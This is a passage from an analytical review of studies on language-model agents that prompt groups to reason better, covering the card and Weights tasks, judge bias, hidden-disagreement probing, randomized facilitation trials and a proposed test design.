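| Card task | 68.9% ± 1.5 | 70.1% ± 1.4 | 70.8% ± 1.4 | 75.7% ± 1.4 |
| Weights Task, human | 76.0% ± 4.3 | 82.0% ± 3.8 | 89.0% ± 3.1 | 90.9% ± 2.9 |
| Weights Task, simulated | 73.6% ± 1.5 | 83.0% ± 1.3 | 82.9% ± 1.3 | 91.5% ± 0.9 |

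FAAF's lead over DPO is clearest on the dialogues that GPT-4o wrote. On the human Weights Task dialogues, the lead is 1.9 points, well within the error. On these dialogues, GPT-4o rated FAAF's interventions as thought-provoking more often than DPO's (90.9 against 79.0 per cent), but rated DPO's as easier to act on (92.0 against 81.8 per cent).

GPT-4o, the judge, also wrote and ranked the training pairs. Nath and colleagues argue that this matters less when the judge sees only two competing texts, but GPT-4o's preferences are the same in every comparison. If it ranks interventions higher when they name particular cards, its pairs teach a model to name cards, and it then scores the model higher for doing so. One of the seven qualities is closeness to the intervention that GPT-4o had preferred. A high win rate is therefore good evidence that a model has learned GPT-4o's preferences, but much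 weaker evidence that it would make a group think harder.

Nath and colleagues ran an ablation, training models on each half of the FAAF loss to test the halves separately. They then used a small reward model to compare these models directly with the other methods.

| Opponent and dialogues | Only the half without the description | Only the half with it | Full loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, card task | 74.0% | 73.2% | 75.6% |
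| DPO, human Weights Task | 76.0% | 72.0% | 74.0% |
| DPO, simulated Weights Task | 70.4% | 70.8% | 72.8% |
| IPO, card task | 53.6% | 54.2% | 79.6% |
| IPO, human Weights Task | 58.0% | 62.0% | 74.0% |
| IPO, simulated Weights Task | 68.6% | 72.2% | 73.7% |

Against DPO, the full loss does about as well as either half alone, so combining the halves explains little of FAAF's advantage over DPO. Against IPO on the card task, combining them adds 25 points. Each half is close to IPO's loss, so each should roughly tie with IPO, as happens on the card task. On the simulated Weights Task, however, each half beats IPO about 70 per cent of the time, which suggests that differences in the training settings also affect these scores.

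The reward model isn't an independent judge either, because it was trained on the same pairs as the models it scored. In the simulated Weights Task pairs, the preferred intervention is usually the longer one, so both the reward model and the trained models may have learned to favour length. Neither judge tests whether a model intervenes at the right time, because every test dialogue stops at a point where the model has to say something.

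### Groups of simulated people

A group can ignore a good question or misunderstand it. *Collaborate, Deliberate, Evaluate* models this by treating the intervention as a proposal that the participants transform. If $\pi^I(a'\mid s)$ is the probability that the agent proposes $a'$ after dialogue $s$, and $\pi^C(a\mid s,a')$ is the probability that the group turns the proposal into $a$, then what happens next follows

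$$P_A(a\mid s)=\sum_{a'}\pi^I(a'\mid s)\,\pi^C(a\mid s,a').$$

Suppose the cards are D, A, 4 and 7, and the agent suggests turning the 7. The group might add the 7 to its earlier choice of A and 4 and submit all three, which is still wrong. The paper proves that the interventions DPO and IPO choose are optimal only if the group doesn't transform them. FAAF's loss has no term for this transformation either, so experiments are needed to find out whether it handles the problem better.

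The experiment ran 50 dialogues of ten turns for each task. A separate copy of GPT-4o-mini played each participant, and the trained model intervened in every turn. In a second, resistant condition, the prompt told participants to acknowledge each intervention but not to act on it. GPT-4o extracted the group's answers and shared beliefs from the dialogue. These are the results for the card task:

| Intervention model | Correct, ordinary | Correct, resistant | Partial credit, ordinary | Partial credit, resistant |
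|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 35.5% | 28.3% | 80.6% | 70.2% |
| DPO | 41.8% | 42.8% | 83.1% | 79.4% |
| FAAF | 48.5% | 52.6% | 85.1% | 84.4% |

FAAF came first on every measure in this table, but the result is less certain than the paper's standard errors of about one point suggest. With 50 independent groups and a success rate near one half, the standard error would be

$$\sqrt{0.5\times0.5/50}\approx 7\text{ points}.$$

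The published errors were probably calculated as if the many answers from the same dialogue were independent. With an error of 7 points on each rate, FAAF's leads of 7 and 10 points over DPO could be due to chance.

In the ordinary Weights Task, groups with DPO agreed on more propositions than groups with FAAF (5.7 against 5.1), but a larger share of those propositions were wrong (16.6 against 7.1 per cent on average). After a correction for errors, DPO was still slightly ahead, at 4.9 against 4.6. In the resistant condition, FAAF led clearly, at 7.8 against 5.3.

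Oddly, groups with FAAF did better when the participants were told not to follow its advice. The paper suggests that they kept restating the agent's points while resisting them, and so converged on a shared view. GPT-4o-mini may also reason better when it is less inclined to go along with suggestions. A condition with no agent would help to separate these explanations, but the study only compares intervention models with one another, so it also can't show whether any of them is better than no agent.

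In later work, Nath and Krishnaswamy (2025), in *Learning "Partner-Aware" Collaborators in Multi-Party Collaboration*, trained the participants instead. Their example has the cards U, S, 8 and 9. A participant plans to turn only the U, and the agent wrongly suggests adding the 8. A good collaborator should reject the suggestion and work out that the other card to turn is the 9. Their method, Interruptible Collaborative Roleplayer or ICR, maximises

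$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^tU_t\Big]-\lambda_H D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_C\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})-\lambda_I D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_C\,\|\,\pi_C^{\text{CF}}).$$

Here $U_t$ is the task reward at turn $t$, $\gamma$ discounts later rewards, and $\lambda_H$ and $\lambda_I$ set the strength of the two penalties. The first penalty keeps the collaborator $\pi_C$ close to a reference model. In the second, $\pi_C^{\text{CF}}$ is the same collaborator with an added line in its prompt saying that the intervention won't help. This penalizes the collaborator whenever an intervention influences it more than it would with that line in the prompt.

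The penalty applies to good questions too. Suppose a question about the 9 raises the chance of the right choice from 20 to 80 per cent, while a collaborator told to disregard it stays at 20. The divergence is $0.8\ln4+0.2\ln\tfrac14\approx0.83$. If a right choice earns a reward of 1, the question raises the expected reward by 0.6, which outweighs the penalty only when $\lambda_I$ is below about 0.72. With a larger $\lambda_I$, training would teach the collaborator to resist helpful questions.

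Nath and Krishnaswamy report substantial gains in both tasks, including more common ground, which training never rewarded directly. Nath concludes from the series of studies that even the best intervention fails if the participants don't respond suitably. This makes scores from simulated groups harder to interpret, because a developer could raise them without changing the intervention model, by making the simulated participants reason better than the people who need help.

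Simulated groups may also respond to discussion differently from people. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) put one human judge and two model judges in each room. Among the judges it calls grounded, the models' accuracy rose from 83.7 to 98.8 per cent after they followed a debate, but they lost the gain when the judges deliberated. The human judges' accuracy rose from 64.9 to 66.7 per cent after the debate, and then to 70.2 per cent during deliberation. *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (2025) had groups of three agents forecast the answers to 202 questions. Groups of copies of one model gained nothing from deliberating, while groups of different models with the same information improved by about 4 per cent. The role-play study also used copies of one model.

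A simulated participant also doesn't lose patience, leave for a better-paid task or feel embarrassed when an agent questions its reasoning in front of others. These are among the main drawbacks of intervening, so a simulation will tend to make frequent questions look less harmful than they are.

### Hidden disagreements in real meetings

*Illusion of Alignment*, published in August 2026, tests a trained model with real groups, looking for disagreements that people haven't noticed. In its opening example, a technical lead tells an engineer to learn "Torch" before debugging some code, and the engineer agrees. The lead means an old version written in the language Lua, but the engineer studies the modern PyTorch.

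The model reads the transcript and writes multiple-choice questions about what the participants meant. Each person answers alone, and different answers reveal a possible disagreement. Asking people directly whether they disagree would miss these cases because they think they agree, and the questions also avoid the need for a judge to decide from the transcript what anyone believes.

To train and score such a model, the researchers needed conversations whose hidden disagreements they already knew. In a real transcript, someone can check whether a question exposed a disagreement, but nobody can count the disagreements that every question missed. The researchers therefore had GPT-5.4 invent two to four points on which two participants unknowingly differed, then write their conversation under an instruction that neither participant may say anything that would reveal those differences.

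This produced 1,200 dialogues for training, 120 for validation and 300 for testing, spread evenly over five kinds of task and six fields. In the test, Gemini 3 Flash played each participant and answered the questions using that participant's private information. GPT-5.4 then checked whether each difference in the answers was meaningful, hidden and new, and matched it to the planted points.

The trained model, IoA-Prober-8B, started from Qwen3-8B, which had an F1 score of 28.0 per cent. It first learned to imitate useful questions that GPT-5.4 had written for 300 of the dialogues. It was then trained on all 1,200 with reinforcement learning that rewarded a higher F1 score, and it reached 51.8 per cent. The best untrained model, GPT-5.4, scored 49.5 per cent. That difference could be chance ($p=0.14$), so the finding is that training brought a small model level with a much larger one. Scores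 stay near 50 per cent because the transcript leaves out what people privately assume. When GPT-5.4 also received participants' private goals, assumptions and thoughts, its score rose to 84.4 per cent.

Planting can add a skew of its own. Every training dialogue contains at least two hidden disagreements, so the model never practises on a conversation in which it should ask nothing. The designers also decide which kinds of disagreement occur. The researchers sorted the planted points and the 116 disagreements that participants later confirmed in real meetings:

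| What the people differ on | Planted | Real meetings |
|---|---|---|
| The meaning of a term | 24.2% | 18.1% |
| Which particular thing they are talking about | 15.8% | 2.6% |
| The standard for success | 23.3% | 31.9% |
| What the task includes | 18.2% | 16.4% |
| What everyone already knows or has decided | 4.8% | 7.8% |
| How to do the work | 13.3% | 20.7% |
| Other | 0.2% | 2.6% |

The Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two columns is about 0.06 bits, and about 60 per cent of it comes from the second row. Part of that gap may be an artefact, because the models were worst at finding this kind of disagreement. The trained model found 37 per cent of the planted examples, compared with 49 to 65 per cent for the other main kinds. Correcting for this would raise the real share only to about 4 per cent, so GPT-5.4 probably planted too many.

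The researchers tested three models on transcripts of 18 working meetings with 43 participants. The meetings averaged 35 minutes and were mostly research discussions between established collaborators. Afterwards, each participant answered questions from all three models without knowing which model had written which set. They then marked whether each difference in their answers was a real disagreement that the meeting had left unresolved.

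| | Qwen3-8B | GPT-5.4 | IoA-Prober-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed by at least one participant, per meeting | 1.67 | 1.89 | 2.89 |
| Confirmed by a majority | 1.11 | 1.22 | 1.89 |
| Confirmed by everyone | 0.72 | 0.61 | 1.22 |
| Votes for the best set of questions | 7 | 9 | 27 |

The trained model found one more disagreement per meeting than GPT-5.4 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.28 to 1.67). The headline figure of 2.89 counts every disagreement that at least one participant confirmed. The researchers defend this rule by arguing that sometimes only the person with the unusual reading can recognise the problem. Under the strictest rule the figure falls to 1.22, but the trained model still leads.

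This is the best evidence so far that training on synthetic dialogue can carry over to human conversation. It doesn't show that anybody's work improved, because the questions came after the meetings and the researchers didn't follow what happened next. Participants judged 94.5 per cent of the differences to be valid, but that figure leaves out questions that everyone answered the same way, which also take up people's time.

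The researchers did measure results in teams of AI agents, using 65 problems in which each agent held part of the information. The teams solved 24.6 per cent through ordinary discussion, 26.2 per cent when the agents searched for their own hidden disagreements, and 35.4 per cent when the trained model asked them questions. Questions from the untrained Qwen3-8B led to almost as much extra discussion, but the teams solved only 27.7 per cent. The content of the questions therefore seems to matter more than the extra discussion, though teams solved only five more problems with the trained model's questions than with the untrained model's.

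### Random assignment with human groups

*LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026) compared groups with and without an AI facilitator. The researchers randomly assigned 138 online groups of three to one of three conditions. Each group chose among three job candidates. Every member had some information the others lacked, and the group could identify the best candidate only by combining it.

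After each new message, GPT-5 scored three possible interventions from 0 to 100: a summary, a nudge to a quiet member, and a case for an alternative candidate. It intervened only if the highest score was above 70, and it wasn't told which candidate was best. All three members chose correctly in 15 of 46 groups (32.6 per cent) without a facilitator. They did so in 26 of 46 groups (56.5 per cent) when the facilitator addressed the whole group, and in the same proportion when it wrote to members privately.

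The gain is large, but the measure counts a group as correct only if its members are unanimous, and groups with a facilitator were much more likely to be unanimous. Some of the improvement may therefore come from persuading the last dissenting member rather than from better reasoning. The study also found direct evidence of better discussion. Groups with a shared facilitator mentioned an average of 2.3 private facts about the best candidate, against 1.7 without one. GPT-5 was prompted rather than trained on preference pairs, so the study supports FAAF's aim but not its method.

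A simple reminder might achieve some of the same effect as an AI facilitator. *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (2025) compared groups that had an AI facilitator, a human facilitator, a single reminder message, or no help. Groups with an AI facilitator shared 2.9 more facts than groups with no help and 1.6 more than groups that got the message.

Asking participants whether they liked the agent is a poor substitute for measuring results. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026), groups divided money among charities, and their average satisfaction was 4.5 whether they had no facilitator or either of two kinds.

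### A test plan for the card task

The card task suits a test of this kind because it has a known answer and each person answers alone before and after the discussion. Whole groups, rather than individuals, should be assigned at random, since everyone in a chat reads the agent's messages. Four conditions would answer most of the open questions:

- no agent
- one fixed message, such as "Before you submit, say what could be on the back of each card"
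- an agent trained on the original preference pairs
- an agent trained on the corrected data.

The last two conditions would show whether correcting the skew affects people. A fifth condition could send the agent's questions at random moments. If groups improved just as much, the agent's choice of when to ask would not be helping them.

The main result should be the change in individual accuracy, which a program can score without a judge model. The study should count unanimity separately so that readers don't mistake agreement for accuracy. The analysis should treat each group as one unit and include groups that break up early, because an irritating agent may drive people away. The original card-task collection discarded nearly a quarter of its conversations, and discarding conversations here could hide that harm.

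Suppose the majority answer is right in 33 per cent of groups without an agent. A developer would need about 66 groups in each condition to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise to 57 per cent, which is about the size of the effect in the hiring study. Detecting a rise to 45 per cent with the same probability would take about 260 groups in each condition. Four conditions of that size would require more than 1,000 groups, twice the existing collection, so it would make sense to start by comparing groups that have the agent with groups that have no agent.

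To count needless interruptions, several annotators should read chats cut off at random moments and at every moment where the agent spoke. They should decide whether a question would help without knowing whether the agent asked one or what happened next. The random moments give an estimate of how many openings the agent missed. The score for timing can then use the earlier assumptions, that an uncorrected mistake costs five times as much as an interruption and that a well-timed question always prevents it. For 100 moments, of which 10 need a question:

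| Agent | Well-timed questions | Needless questions | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Asks 12 times | 6 | 6 | $6\times5-12=18$ |
| Asks every time | 10 | 90 | $10\times5-100=-50$ |

In this example, an agent that speaks in every turn, as the trained models did in the role-play study, catches every mistake but still leaves the group worse off than if it had said nothing.
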